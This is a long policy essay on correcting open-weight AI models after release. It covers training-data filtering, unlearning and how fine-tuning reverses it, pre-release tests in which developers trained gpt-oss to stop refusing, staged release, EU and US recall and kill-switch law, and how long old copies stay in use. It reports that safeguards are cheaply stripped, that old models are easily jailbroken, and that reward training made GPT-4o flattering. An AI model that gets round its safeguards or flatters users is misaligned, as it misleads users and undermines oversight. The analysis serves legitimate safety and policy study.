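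Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, made the missing knowledge harder to restore by removing individual words and phrases from the training data instead of whole documents. They used medicine as a harmless substitute for dangerous subjects. Their largest model, with 1.8 billion weights, predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with one seven-thousandth of the computing. Removing whole documents had a much weaker effect, equivalent to training with about one-thirtieth of the computing.

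In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) filtered the training data and also periodically trained the model to become worse at predicting medical text. A model with 1 billion weights trained this way needed over 20 times as much fine-tuning to match an unfiltered model on medical text as one that had only been filtered. These models are much smaller than gpt-oss-120b, so it is uncertain how well the results would carry over.

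None of this would have prevented the wrong drug dose in gpt-oss-120b. A hospital wants a model that knows the right dose, and leaving medicine out of the training data would remove both the right dose and the wrong one. OpenAI could have removed only the documents with the wrong dose if it had known about the mistake before training began.

### Why filtering did little for gpt-oss

OpenAI filtered the training data for gpt-oss, with disappointing results. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) reports that the company reused a filter from GPT-4o for material on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and cut several biology datasets roughly in half.

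To test the cut, the OpenAI team compared gpt-oss-120b with o4-mini, a hosted model of similar general ability whose biology data OpenAI had not cut in the same way. The team trained o4-mini not to refuse, so that refusals wouldn't hide its ability. If the cut had worked, o4-mini should have scored higher on biology, but the two models scored about the same.

Casper and colleagues fairly call this filtering ineffective, but that doesn't contradict *Deep Ignorance*, because the two projects removed very different amounts of data. O'Brien's team dropped every flagged document, while OpenAI kept about half of the affected biology data. A model trained on 50 descriptions of a laboratory technique instead of 100 may still learn it. The comparison between gpt-oss-120b and o4-mini is also less controlled, because they are separate products that may differ in many ways, whereas O'Brien's models differed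 only in their training data.

OpenAI's team saw a possible benefit in the result, since an attacker might gain little by restoring data whose absence had made so little difference. The team didn't test this and lists that as a limitation of the study.

### Training a model to resist tampering

A developer can also try to protect a model that has already learned something dangerous. Some methods, known as unlearning, aim to erase the knowledge. Others simulate tampering during training and adjust the weights so that the model stays safe after being tampered with. If either approach worked reliably, a developer could protect a finished model without repeating the most expensive part of its training.

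So far, small amounts of further training usually undo both. Developers of these defences often report that they withstand thousands of training examples. Casper and colleagues find that even the best last for only a few hundred steps when other researchers test them. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025), in *International AI Safety Report*, report that reversing unlearning takes fewer than 100 examples. According to the UK AI Security Institute's *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems*, the process takes minutes.

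One reason is that unlearning tends to hide knowledge rather than remove it, so the model has little to relearn. Methods that withstand more retraining often make the model less fluent and less knowledgeable in general. These defences can still protect people who run the published weights unchanged, but a developer can't count on them to remain in derivatives.

A lasting defence that made the weights hard to change could also hinder a hospital trying to repair its own copy. Researchers hope to block only harmful training, but training a model on the safe dose of a toxic drug may resemble training it on poisoning.

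### Testing what an attacker could do

Before releasing gpt-oss, OpenAI tested how dangerous others could make it. Wallace and colleagues acted as a skilled attacker with a computing budget of at least a million dollars. They trained one version to stop refusing unsafe requests, and it then refused almost none while keeping its general abilities. They trained others to be as capable as possible in biology or hacking.

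The biology version scored below OpenAI's hosted model o3 on every internal test but one, where it scored one point higher. On tests by the non-profit SecureBio, it did about as well as o3 and 3 to 5 points better than the open-weight DeepSeek R1. The hacking version improved only slightly, and it completed none of the attacks in simulated computer networks without hints.

OpenAI had already judged o3 to be below its "High" risk level. In biology, a model at that level could give novices meaningful help in creating a known biological threat. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the company's safety advisers concluded that the altered gpt-oss-120b was also below that level. The results contributed to the decision to publish the weights.

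Testing how dangerous fine-tuning could make a model before releasing its weights can partly make up for being unable to recall it. If the worst version anyone could make is tolerable, the developer is less likely to need a recall. But OpenAI's 2025 test measured the worst its own team could do with fairly small training sets and simple tools. Fine-tuning methods and tools improve after release, so a model that passed can become more dangerous even though its published weights stay the same.

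OpenAI also weighed how much gpt-oss would add to the danger from models already available. On most of the biology tests, another open-weight model already scored about as well. Wallace and colleagues warn that one developer after another could use this reasoning to release a slightly stronger model, until one of those models is truly dangerous.

Casper and colleagues knew of no other leading open-weight model whose developer had reported such tests before release. There has since been at least one. *A Safe Path to Open Weights* describes how Thinking Machines, an American company, tested its Inkling models before publishing them in July 2026 by training them to comply with harmful requests. The company found that the models added little to the risk from existing open-weight models.

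### Hosting a model before publishing it

In a staged release, the developer first offers the model only on its own machines and publishes the weights later, if at all. The idea dates back to at least 2019, when OpenAI held back the full version of GPT-2 because it feared misuse (Axios, *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model*, 2026).

Thinking Machines proposes starting with a small group of users, then opening the hosted model to the public, and publishing the weights only if the evidence supports it. The company can also let customers fine-tune the model without giving them the weights. Before publication, it can monitor how people use the model and withdraw access at any time. Hosted fine-tuning should also help it find early the faults that derivatives will have.

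During these stages, the developer can correct the model in every way it can correct any hosted model. If OpenAI had offered gpt-oss-120b this way and a pharmacist had reported the wrong dose, the company could have retrained the model before anyone downloaded it.

Z.ai trained GLM-5.3 to find security flaws in software, but the model's skill at exploiting them rose more than intended, from 24.4% to 54.4% on one test (*GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*). In August 2026, the company therefore held back the weights for about two weeks while selected security companies examined the model. It acknowledged that it wouldn't be able to control how people used or changed the model after releasing the weights (Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026)).

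Two weeks gives defenders some time to repair their software, but it doesn't make the model worse at hacking. Filtering would be little help either, because defenders and attackers need much the same knowledge to find flaws.

### Tendencies and surprises

Filtering seems to work much better on knowledge than on tendencies. O'Brien and colleagues discuss two earlier projects that removed toxic text from training data. After safety training, the resulting models were sometimes easier to provoke into bad behaviour than models trained on the toxic text. O'Brien's team suspects that this is because explaining a laboratory procedure requires precise facts that appear in few documents, whereas a model can be rude without any specific knowledge.

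Flattery is also a tendency, and people agree with and praise one another in all kinds of ordinary writing, so removing a small set of documents could not prevent it. Even a perfect filter would not have removed the reward signal that made GPT-4o more flattering in April 2025.

A second limit, which applies to knowledge as well, is that safeguards built in before release cover only the faults developers thought to look for. O'Brien's filter began with a list of terms from hazardous biology, and OpenAI's worst-case tests covered biology and hacking. Both would have missed a wrong dose for a common drug. Developers correct models after release largely because of unanticipated faults like this.

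A filter on training data is also one of the slowest safeguards to revise. Casper and colleagues note that a developer may not discover that it filtered badly until the end of a long training run, and may then have to retrain the model from scratch.

Staged release is the only measure here that gives a developer a chance to correct unexpected behavior, but only if the behavior appears while the model is still hosted. Two weeks of public use would have exposed GPT-4o's flattery, which people noticed within days. It might not have exposed Claude Opus 4.6's willingness to write explicit material, which became news six months after release. Testers looking only for hacking skills might have missed both.

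Thinking Machines has not yet decided what evidence a model needs to move from one stage to the next. Tse and colleagues would suspend a release if testing showed unacceptable risk. If the danger was discovered only after publication, they would have to rely on others, such as the websites that distribute the model and the people defending against its misuse.

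## What can law require once copies have spread?

A developer that has published a model's weights can take down its own download page and try to enforce its licence terms. Governments can order it to do more. In the European Union, they can now order a recall, a remedy designed for products such as cars and household appliances.

### The EU's power to recall a model

Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the EU AI Act's rules on general-purpose models, which can do many kinds of task. Its main power, set out in the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 93*, is to request that a provider comply with its basic duties, reduce a serious risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. Under the Act, a provider is the company that puts a model on the market, even if it runs no copies itself, so OpenAI is the provider of gpt-oss-120b.

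A provider that doesn't comply with such a request risks a fine under Article 101 of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

Before the Commission can demand measures against a risk, it has to evaluate the model and find serious grounds for concern about a systemic risk, roughly one that could affect the EU as a whole. It can appoint independent experts for the evaluation and ask for access to the model, according to the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 92*. The clause on recall adds no condition to the general one that a measure be "necessary and appropriate". In theory, the Commission could recall a model over a wrong drug dose, though it might have to defend such a drastic step in court. It can also negotiate first. If the provider offers commitments that would deal with a systemic risk, the Commission can make them binding and close the matter.

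Providers of models that were on the market before 2 August 2025 have until August 2027 to meet their duties under the Act. OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b three days after the 2025 cutoff, so the extension does not apply to it.

### What would recalling a file involve?

The Act defines recall and withdrawal for AI systems (finished products such as the discharge-letter software) but not for models. Withdrawing a system means trying to stop anyone further along the supply chain from making it available. Recalling a system means trying to get it back from the organisations using it, take it out of service or disable it.

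A provider can do all of this for a hosted model by no longer answering requests. OpenAI can't disable gpt-oss-120b on other people's machines, but it could delete its download page, ask other websites to delete theirs, publish a warning and offer a corrected version. Such a recall might comply with the law even if most copies kept running, because the definitions cover measures "aiming" at a result and don't require the result. A court might take a stricter view.

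Stopping new downloads is more realistic. Springlex's *Article 93 Power to request measures* quotes the Act's definition of making a model available, which includes free supply in the course of a commercial activity. OpenAI therefore can't avoid an order on the grounds that its weights are free. A hobbyist who uploads a copy is probably not engaged in a commercial activity. Article 93 also applies only to providers, so the Commission can't use it to order a hospital to delete a file or Hugging Face to remove a stranger's upload.

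According to Özcan and colleagues, the EU's voluntary code of practice for these models also acknowledges that developers can hardly monitor open weights after release. It instead encourages safeguards before release, clear documentation and warnings to the people who build on the model.

### Shutdown duties in the United States

American bills have concentrated on shutting models down. California's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) would have applied to models that took more than 10²⁶ operations to train, at a computing cost of more than $100 million. Before training such a model, a developer would have had to build the ability to promptly carry out a "full shutdown".

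Developers of open weights feared that they could never comply with a shutdown requirement for downloaded copies. The version that the legislature passed avoids this problem by defining a full shutdown as stopping training and turning off any copies and derivatives "controlled by a developer". A hospital's downloaded copy and another firm's fine-tune fall outside that definition.

SB 1047 would have restricted open weights earlier, when the developer decided whether to publish them. It would have barred a developer from releasing a model if the model or its derivatives posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, such as a chemical attack with mass casualties. The developer's tests would have had to consider what other people might do by modifying the model. OpenAI did something similar voluntarily when it trained dangerous versions of gpt-oss before publishing the weights.

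The bill's definition of a derivative seems to contain a drafting mistake. Read literally, it covers a fine-tuned copy only if the fine-tuning cost more than $10 million. That would exclude almost every fine-tune on Hugging Face, including the cheap ones that remove a model's refusals.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024 and convened a group of experts to develop another approach, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025). The resulting law, SB 53, took effect on 1 January 2026 and requires large developers to adopt safety frameworks, as Akin Gump's *Executive Order N-5-26* explains. They must also report serious incidents to the state. Publishing weights counts as deploying a model under SB 53, so open-weight developers must publish the same safety information as others. But the law does not require developers to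 shut down models and gives the state no power to withdraw them. Winshell (2025), in *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line*, reports that legislators weakened the law after lobbying by the technology industry.

New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, is due to take effect on 1 January 2027. Late amendments brought it close to California's law. The act requires developers to report serious incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California, but does not require them to shut down or recall a model.

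In September 2026, after a series of incidents with AI agents, Newsom ordered state agencies to draft new safety rules that include a "kill switch" like the one in the vetoed bill, according to *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies* (Kuang, 2026).

### The federal kill switch bill

Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) in the U.S. House of Representatives on 23 July. Under the bill, the Department of Homeland Security would require certain companies to be able to stop a model from answering, cut off its users and shut it down. After a serious incident, the department could order a company to take these steps and fine it up to $20 million a day for disobeying. Serious incidents include unintended behaviour that kills at least 10 people or causes $100 million of damage. Ordinary flattery would not qualify, while a wrong drug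 dose could, but probably only after it had harmed a great many patients.

The "AI Kill Switch" bill covers companies that offer an expensive model through an interface or hosted service and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year. Rep. Ted Lieu said in August that the bill as written would not affect open-weight models, but he didn't rule out adding them to an alert system later (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *‘AI Kill Switch’ bill needs to be passed this year* (2026)).

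The bill's text is less clear than Lieu's summary. A company can be covered without having developed the model, so a cloud company that earned enough from hosting someone else's open-weight model would have to be able to shut down its own copies. If a developer hosts a model and also publishes its weights, the bill would require it to be able to shut down "such technology", but unlike SB 1047, the bill doesn't limit this requirement to copies the developer controls. The department would have to resolve this in its rules. It would also have to consider how the weights are made available when deciding which companies and models to cover.

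The bill also lists milder measures for the department to consider, including moving customers to an earlier version of the model. This makes old snapshots useful in an emergency, if the company still has one ready to run.

In late November the bill was still in committee, though Lieu wanted it passed before the current Congress ends, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). A separate bill in Congress, the FRONTIER Act, would as introduced bar states from imposing new duties on AI developers in areas such as incident reporting and outside audits. A Senate draft from September would also override state AI laws, but it would let the federal government block unsafe models, according to Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026). That power is most useful before publication, when the developer still has the only copy.

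### When does a modifier become responsible?

The software firm that turned gpt-oss-120b into a discharge-letter model has the duties of a new model's provider only if it used enough computing power in the modification. Under guidelines the Commission published in July 2025, someone who modifies a general-purpose model becomes the provider of the result if the modification took more than a third of the computing that trained the original. If training the original took 3 × 10²⁴ operations, for example, the modification would have to take more than 10²⁴. Even then, the new provider has duties only for the modification, such as documenting the data it added.

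American texts draw the line in other places.

| Text | When a modifier takes on a developer's duties |
|---|---|
| EU AI Act, under the Commission's guidelines | The modification takes more than a third of the original training computing |
| SB 1047 (vetoed) | The fine-tuning takes at least 3 × 10²⁵ operations and costs more than $10 million |
| SB 53 | The modifier's own training takes more than 10²⁶ operations |
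| AI Kill Switch Act (not passed) | No test for modification; the bill covers hosts with enough revenue from the model |

Hardly any fine-tuning comes near these figures. O'Brien and colleagues taught their filtered models hazardous biology with about 0.06% of the original training data. Someone could therefore undo the filtering with less than a five-hundredth of the computing that would make them a provider in the EU. The amount of computing used is a poor guide to how much a modification changed the model's behaviour.

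There is a good reason to set the threshold high, though. Hugging Face hosts millions of models, many of them by students and hobbyists. If a rule made each of their makers a provider, regulators would have to process too much paperwork about harmless models. A test based on what the modification does would identify harmful models more accurately, but a regulator would have to run it on each derivative, and a hobbyist could not know in advance which rules applied.

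The discharge-letter firm would fall below every threshold in the table, but it sells an AI system, and the AI Act lets national authorities order the operator of a system that presents a risk to correct, withdraw or recall it. For this kind of fault, that power is more promising than Article 93, because the firm knows which hospitals bought its software and can send them a new version. Someone would still have to notice the wrong dose in that particular product.

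Student models, which are trained on another model's answers, are harder to fit into these rules because they are not modified copies of the teacher. The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 counted a student of one of the largest models as a large model itself if the computing used to make it cost more than $5 million. This would have placed the duties on whoever trained the student, not on the teacher's developer.

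### Orders to delete a model

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, has ordered companies to destroy models. In its best-known case, the FTC alleged that Everalbum, which ran the photo storage app Ever, had misled users about its use of face recognition and had kept the photos of people who closed their accounts. Everalbum had also used some customers' photos to develop face recognition technology, which it sold to businesses. A 2021 settlement required the company to delete the photos of former users and any models or algorithms it had developed with its users' photos.

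An order like this binds the company it names, its employees and agents, and others who knowingly act together with it. That was enough in Everalbum's case because the company had kept its models to itself. If it had published the weights, a stranger who downloaded them and had never heard of the case would have had no duty to delete anything. The FTC would have had to find that person and show that they had broken the law themselves.

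An order can have some effect on copies outside a company when the company knows who has them. In 2023 the FTC accused the pharmacy chain Rite Aid of using a face recognition system that wrongly flagged customers as shoplifters. The settlement required Rite Aid to delete the images it had collected and any algorithms developed from them, and to instruct third parties to delete theirs. A developer of open weights could send such an instruction to its business partners, but not to anonymous downloaders.

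Deletion may also be the wrong remedy for a model that has already spread. It would remove the developer's copy, which someone might need to work out a repair, but leave everyone else's. The AI Kill Switch Act instead requires a company under an emergency order to preserve the weights so that investigators can study them.

### Acting through websites and cloud companies

A single government order can affect every user of a hosted model. In June 2026, the US Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to export Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5 to any foreign person, inside or outside the United States. Anthropic could not check every user's nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for all its customers worldwide, according to Khawam (2026) in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*. Khawam argues that export controls can still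 reduce the risks of published weights, but only if governments apply them at the right points.

A month later, a dispute began over whether the government should restrict open-weight models, especially Chinese ones. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent threatened sanctions against their makers. The Commerce Department had earlier considered putting several Chinese laboratories on its Entity List, which would have stopped American companies from using their models without a licence. Anthropic and Nvidia both opposed a blanket ban, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic and Nvidia come out against blanket bans on open-weight AI models* (2026). Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei called open models without dangerous abilities a public good. He wanted the government to control exports of powerful chips, prevent large-scale distillation and require safety tests for any sufficiently powerful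 model, open or closed. Both companies have a commercial interest in the dispute, since Anthropic competes with open models and accuses some of their makers of copying Claude, while Nvidia sells the chips that run them.

MacCarthy (2026), who teaches technology policy at Georgetown University, argues in *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* that the government should test open models and outlaw any that fail, but that banning them as a class would be a terrible idea. MacCarthy would enforce bans on individual models through intermediaries. Most people get weights from a platform such as Hugging Face or run them on machines rented from Amazon, Google or Microsoft, and US law can reach all of these companies. A banned model would still exist, but ordinary businesses would avoid it as they avoid stolen credit cards. Governments already outlaw child sexual abuse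 material and copyright infringement even though some people break those laws.

The main objection to a US ban is that it would bind legitimate American companies and researchers but not bad actors abroad. The reporter Tony Peng, whom MacCarthy quotes, argues that weights spread around the world within minutes of publication, so bad actors could still download them. The American companies and researchers would also lose the benefits of open models, including the chance to repair a model without waiting for its developer.

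MacCarthy overstates the case in replying that bad actors would still need a platform or a cloud company. LLaMA spread by torrent in 2023 without any platform's help, and gpt-oss-120b runs on a single data-centre graphics processor, which a small company can buy. The argument is stronger for very large models such as Moonshot's Kimi K3, because few people own enough hardware to run one.

Banning a model from hosting platforms would probably work best against a fault that no user wants. If regulators declared the old gpt-oss-120b unsafe because it gave wrong drug doses, Hugging Face could replace the file with a warning, cloud companies could drop the model from their catalogues, and most hospitals would be glad to know. But someone who wants a model to help make a weapon would want to keep a copy, and one copy is enough. A platform ban is weakest against such users, and the political argument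 is mostly about them.

Cloud companies' control also varies. When Amazon offers an open-weight model in its catalogue, it knows which customers are using the model and can remove it. When a customer rents an empty machine and loads a file onto it, the cloud company may not know what the file is, and checking would mean inspecting customers' private data. SB 1047 would have dealt with part of this problem. It would have required operators of large computing clusters to know their customers and be able to shut down machines being used to train an advanced model, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047*. Training such a model is easy to notice because it takes thousands of processors for weeks, but running a downloaded one takes far fewer and looks like any other work.

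### Beyond the border

A US order would do little to stop a website in another country from hosting the same files. MacCarthy considers this the real enforcement problem and proposes cooperation with China, on the grounds that the two countries already work together against online child abuse networks and scam centres. The United States could also make safety testing a condition of access to its market. Cooperation would require both governments to want the same models removed, which is easier to imagine for a model that helps people make biological weapons than for one that is merely unreliable.

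The EU's AI Act normally requires providers from outside the EU to appoint a representative there, so that regulators have someone to contact. But it exempts most open-source models from this duty unless they pose a systemic risk, and a company with no offices or sales in Europe might ignore a fine.

Some people want copies that no foreign government can reach. In *Where the Weight Lies*, Meyers (2026) asks what a ban on open weights would mean for digital sovereignty, a country's control over the technology it depends on. The June export order is perhaps open-model advocates' best argument on this point. A European hospital that used Claude Fable 5 lost access to it because of a decision in Washington that had nothing to do with the hospital. If the hospital had been running downloaded weights, its software would have kept working.

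## How much do uncorrected copies matter once better models exist?

According to the argument from obsolescence, users keep moving to better models, so faulty copies fall out of use without anyone having to track them down. A hospital that runs downloaded weights can keep them as long as it likes, but it may not want to, because sooner or later a newer model will write better discharge letters and cost less to run. When the hospital switches, the old model's wrong drug dose stops reaching patients, even though nobody recalled the model and the file may still be on a disk.

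A better model makes uncorrected copies matter less only if it is free of the fault and people switch to it reasonably quickly. It may not be free of the fault if it was trained on the old model's answers. Several kinds of data show how quickly people switch, but each is far from complete.

### How quickly do customers leave a hosted model?

OpenRouter is a marketplace through which software can call hundreds of hosted models, so switching models is about as easy there as anywhere. *The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure* (2026) tracked the ten models on which OpenRouter's customers spent the most. After four weeks 70% were still in the top ten, and after twelve weeks only 35% were. The ranking of companies changed more slowly, with 80% of the top ten still there after twelve weeks, so many customers were probably moving to a newer model from the same company. But a top-ten list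 doesn't show how much a model is used after it drops out, and a model in twentieth place may still answer millions of requests a day.

Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues (2025), in *State of AI*, grouped OpenRouter users by the month in which they first used a model and counted how many came back later. Most groups shrank fast, but about 40% of those who started with Claude 4 Sonnet in May 2025, or with Gemini 2.5 Pro in June, were still using it five months later. People who started using GPT-4o mini in its launch month also tended to stay, while those who started later soon left.

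Aubakirova and colleagues think people keep using an old model if it was the first to do a particular job for them, because they have built software around it and have little reason to rebuild. If so, much of the lasting use of old models is in finished products, where a fault can affect many people who never chose the model. Most applications also depend on one model at a time, and only 35.8% used more than one in April 2026, the latest month of the spending data.

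People still use old open-weight models through hosted services too. *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026) examined requests sent through AI Ping, a Chinese routing service, in the last three months of 2025. DeepSeek's V3 and R1 still came first, with 32% of requests among the models shown, although DeepSeek had since released V3.1 and V3.2. The 32% combines related versions, so it may include some updated ones. A single quarter also can't show whether use of V3 and R1 was declining.

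*The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) shows Meta's share of open-model use on OpenRouter falling from 37.4% in January 2025 to zero by August. This may overstate how quickly people stopped using Meta's models, because OpenRouter provided figures for only the ten most-used open models each month, and "zero" means that no Meta model was among them.

A model's use can also grow while its share of traffic falls. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026) reports that by July 2026, closed models from the four leading US laboratories had only 23% of OpenRouter's traffic, yet their total use was still rising. If all traffic triples while an old model's share halves, that model answers 50% more requests and, at the same error rate, makes 50% more mistakes.

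### Do people stop using old downloads?

Companies that run models on their own machines don't appear in OpenRouter's data. Download counts cover some of them, but poorly. By 23 May 2026, Lambert and Brand had counted 152.4 million downloads of an 8-billion-weight Llama 3.1 model from 2024 and 31.2 million of a small Llama 2 model from 2023. These are running totals, so they can't fall even if everyone stops using the models. Download counts also include repeated automated downloads and miss copies that people share privately.

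Lambert and Brand find that downloads generally agree with other measures of use, but Meta's models are an exception. They ranked second in total downloads in March 2026, long after they had dropped out of OpenRouter's top ten. About 11% of the new derivatives published on Hugging Face in February 2026 were also based on Meta's models. So some developers were still building on Llama after many hosted customers had switched to other models, and a fault in an old Llama model could still enter new products.

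Monthly downloads are more useful for measuring decline. For Stable Diffusion 1.5, they halved roughly every eleven months after Runway deleted the original, though one model is limited evidence.

A more direct method is to query the servers that run the models. Ollama, a free program for running open-weight models on one's own computer, normally accepts requests only from that computer. But thousands of users have opened it to the internet without a password, so anyone can list the models on their computers. Xu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Ollama in the Wild*, scanned the internet for such servers every day for a year, starting in February 2025, and found about 13,000 on an average day.

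The scan saw each server address on a median of five days, but the models persisted much longer. Llama 3, which Meta released in April 2024, appeared on 360 of the 362 days with data. Dividing its count by the total number of server observations suggests that about one server in nine had it under its standard name. New servers must have kept appearing with the old model installed.

The scan also shows that these owners rarely install updates. Xu and colleagues took five security flaws in Ollama itself and checked whether servers with a flawed version later got a fixed one. At most 2.90% did. Flawed versions often became less common anyway, which fits the argument from obsolescence. For one flaw, their share fell from 55% to 24% in seven months, mainly because old servers disappeared and new ones ran newer software. But for a flaw that could let an attacker run code on the server, the share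 of servers with a vulnerable version rose from 7.9% to 9.3%, because people kept setting up new servers with a version from 2024.

These updates were to a program. Owners probably replace a model's weights no more often, because that usually takes more testing. But people who leave a server open to the world may be unusually careless about updates. The scan misses servers behind a firewall, which is where a hospital should keep its own. It also treats each internet address as a server, so an upgrade that came with a new address would be counted as a departure.

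A model on a server's list may also be idle, or someone other than the server's owner may have put it there. *Offene Ollama-Server tragen oft fremde Spuren* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that the security company Rapid7 scanned 7,675 open Ollama servers in November 2026 and found signs of outside access on 54.8% of them. The number of exposed servers is uncertain too. *The AI Supply Chain Has a Security Problem* (Paganini, 2026) reports that researchers at Mysterium VPN found 36,769 exposed AI endpoints, not limited to Ollama.

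### Estimating the faults that remain

With figures for use, a developer could estimate what its correction leaves behind:

faults per day = the sum, over kinds of copy, of daily requests × uncorrected share × fault rate

In this invented example, a model gets 10 million requests a day and gives faulty answers to 1% of them, or 100,000. The alias receives 70% of the requests, pinned snapshots 20% and open copies 10%. The developer then fixes only the model behind the alias.

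| Kind of copy | Requests a day | Uncorrected share | Faults a day just after the fix | What happens next | Faults from then on |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alias | 7 million | 0% | 0 | Stays fixed | 0 |
| Pinned snapshots | 2 million | 100% | 20,000 | Use stays constant for 180 days, then the snapshots shut down | 3.6 million |
| Open copies | 1 million | 100% | 10,000 | Use halves every year | About 5.3 million |

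The fix cuts faults from 100,000 to 30,000 a day. The pinned snapshots then produce 20,000 × 180 = 3.6 million more before they shut down. The open copies' daily faults halve each year, so their total is the starting rate times 365 days, divided by the natural logarithm of 2 (about 0.693), which gives 5.27 million. Half of those faults come in the first year. Open copies start with half as many requests as pinned ones but cause more faults in total because they have no shutdown date.

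The copies that the fix missed produce about 8.9 million faults in total. The alias would have produced that many in 127 days, so delaying its fix by about four months would cause as many faults as all of those copies. Fixing the alias quickly therefore matters a great deal when a fault is common and mild. Shutting down the pinned snapshots after 60 days instead of 180 would prevent another 2.4 million faults.

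The least certain assumption is that open use halves every year, because Stable Diffusion 1.5 is weak evidence for it. The total would be 1.3 million if open use halved every three months and 26 million if it halved every five years. The fault rate may also change from 1%. Users who notice a wrong dose have a reason to leave, which would lower the rate among those who remain. If the fault is flattery, the rate could rise instead, because users who like being flattered may stay, as some users' loyalty to GPT-4o suggests.

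### When one copy is enough

This calculation works badly for rare, severe harms. Suppose the fault is that the model will help someone make a biological weapon if they word the request cleverly. Fixing the alias corrects the model for 70% of ordinary use, but it might remove almost none of the danger, because people who want a weapon look for a copy that answers. If the newest version refuses, they can download an old one, and a single capable copy may be enough for them to succeed.

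Averages also make very small chances look negligible. Suppose, again with invented figures, that a million people hold a model and each has a one in ten million chance per year of causing a catastrophe with it. The chance of at least one catastrophe is about 10% in a year and 63% over ten years. Deleting half the copies would lower the ten-year figure to 39%, but only if the dangerous holders were as likely as everyone else to delete theirs.

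Mcmurchie (2026) made a similar case in *You can't patch yesterday's AI*, posted on the forum LessWrong in November. Mcmurchie noticed while trying out old language models that they were easy to jailbreak. Better safety methods go into new models but don't reach those already released. Mcmurchie therefore expects Claude Fable 5.2, Anthropic's strongest public model today, to be trivial to jailbreak in 2035, while some of its abilities, above all in biology, will be just as deadly as they are now.

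Anthropic will probably have shut Fable 5.2 down by 2035, and until then it can put new classifiers in front of the old weights. But Mcmurchie's argument requires only an open-weight model of similar ability, which Mcmurchie thinks could appear next year.

The argument is stronger for some dangers than for others. Mcmurchie's examples, which the post calls guesswork, include crashing planes by attacking air traffic control and hijacking electric cars en masse. Such attacks rely on flaws in particular software, and its owners have until 2035 to find and fix them with help from better AI. An old model's hacking skills should therefore become somewhat less useful, except against systems that nobody updates. The weaknesses a pathogen exploits in the human body can't be fixed this way. Vaccines and early detection could improve, but it would be rash to count on them against a pathogen nobody has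 seen.

### What does an old copy add?

Critics of this kind of argument ask what difference the copy makes. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) calls this difference marginal risk, meaning the danger an open model adds to what people already face from closed models and older technology such as web search. The paper proposes assessing it by first specifying who might misuse the model and how, then examining the existing risk and the defences against it. The next steps are to look for evidence that open models make things worse, consider how hard the extra risk is to defend against, and state any assumptions. The paper checked seven studies of misuse against this list and found six incomplete.

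The risk from a language model that gives accurate information about a dangerous pathogen depends on how much it adds to what people can already find on the internet. Kapoor and colleagues cite two studies from 2024 in which language models did not significantly improve people's access to the information needed for a biological attack. Models have become far more capable since, so that result is weak evidence about current ones, but it still applies to the models of 2024, many of which people continue to download.

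OpenAI and Thinking Machines have since made the same comparison before publishing their own weights. For an old copy, this means asking what a malicious user would do without it. If a stronger open model gives the same help, deleting the old copy achieves little, but this is hardly reassuring because it depends on a more dangerous model being available.

The marginal risk from old copies can also rise as newer models get safer. If every new model reliably refused to help with a weapon, an old one that didn't would be more valuable to an attacker. This effect is probably small now, since people can strip the refusals from new open-weight models too. It would become important if developers found safeguards that people couldn't remove.

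For faults that nobody seeks out, such as a wrong dose or a broken table, obsolescence and marginal risk lead to the same conclusion. Suppose the hospital's old model gets 10 doses wrong in every 1,000 letters and a newer model gets 1 wrong. Keeping the old model means nine extra errors per 1,000 letters until the hospital switches. If the alternative were overworked doctors who make 20 errors per 1,000 letters, the old model would still be an improvement. The estimate of faults per day works well for these cases, provided that someone also considers how much harm each fault does.

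Most people will no longer be flattered once they move to a more candid model, but those who prefer flattery may keep an old copy on purpose.

Old image generators can still be used to make sexual images of real people without their consent after better models exist, and the marginal risk is high. Kapoor and colleagues found that open image generators had made it much easier for people without special skills to produce such images, and that many of these models could run on a phone or laptop. Newer generators may produce better images, but old ones are already good enough to humiliate someone. Kapoor and colleagues expect people to keep misusing released models even if future ones have strong safeguards, which is Mcmurchie's point about a harm that is already happening. They think stopping the spread of the general models is usually infeasible, and favour removing the images and the models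 tailored for abuse.

They reached a different answer about hacking. In 2024 they judged that open models added little risk in finding software flaws, since attackers already had automated tools and defenders could use the same models. They assumed defenders would keep better access to the best tools. Z.ai's decision to hold back GLM-5.3 in August 2026 shows that a developer can no longer assume this about a new model. The models of 2024 matter even less to hackers now, because much better ones are available.

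Biological weapons are the hardest case for the hope that old copies will stop mattering once better models exist. An attacker needs a model that is good enough, no matter how few people still use it or how far it lags behind the best. The marginal-risk argument is reassuring only while the model adds little to what people can already find or do. Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that their marginal-risk framework can't account for risks nobody has thought of.
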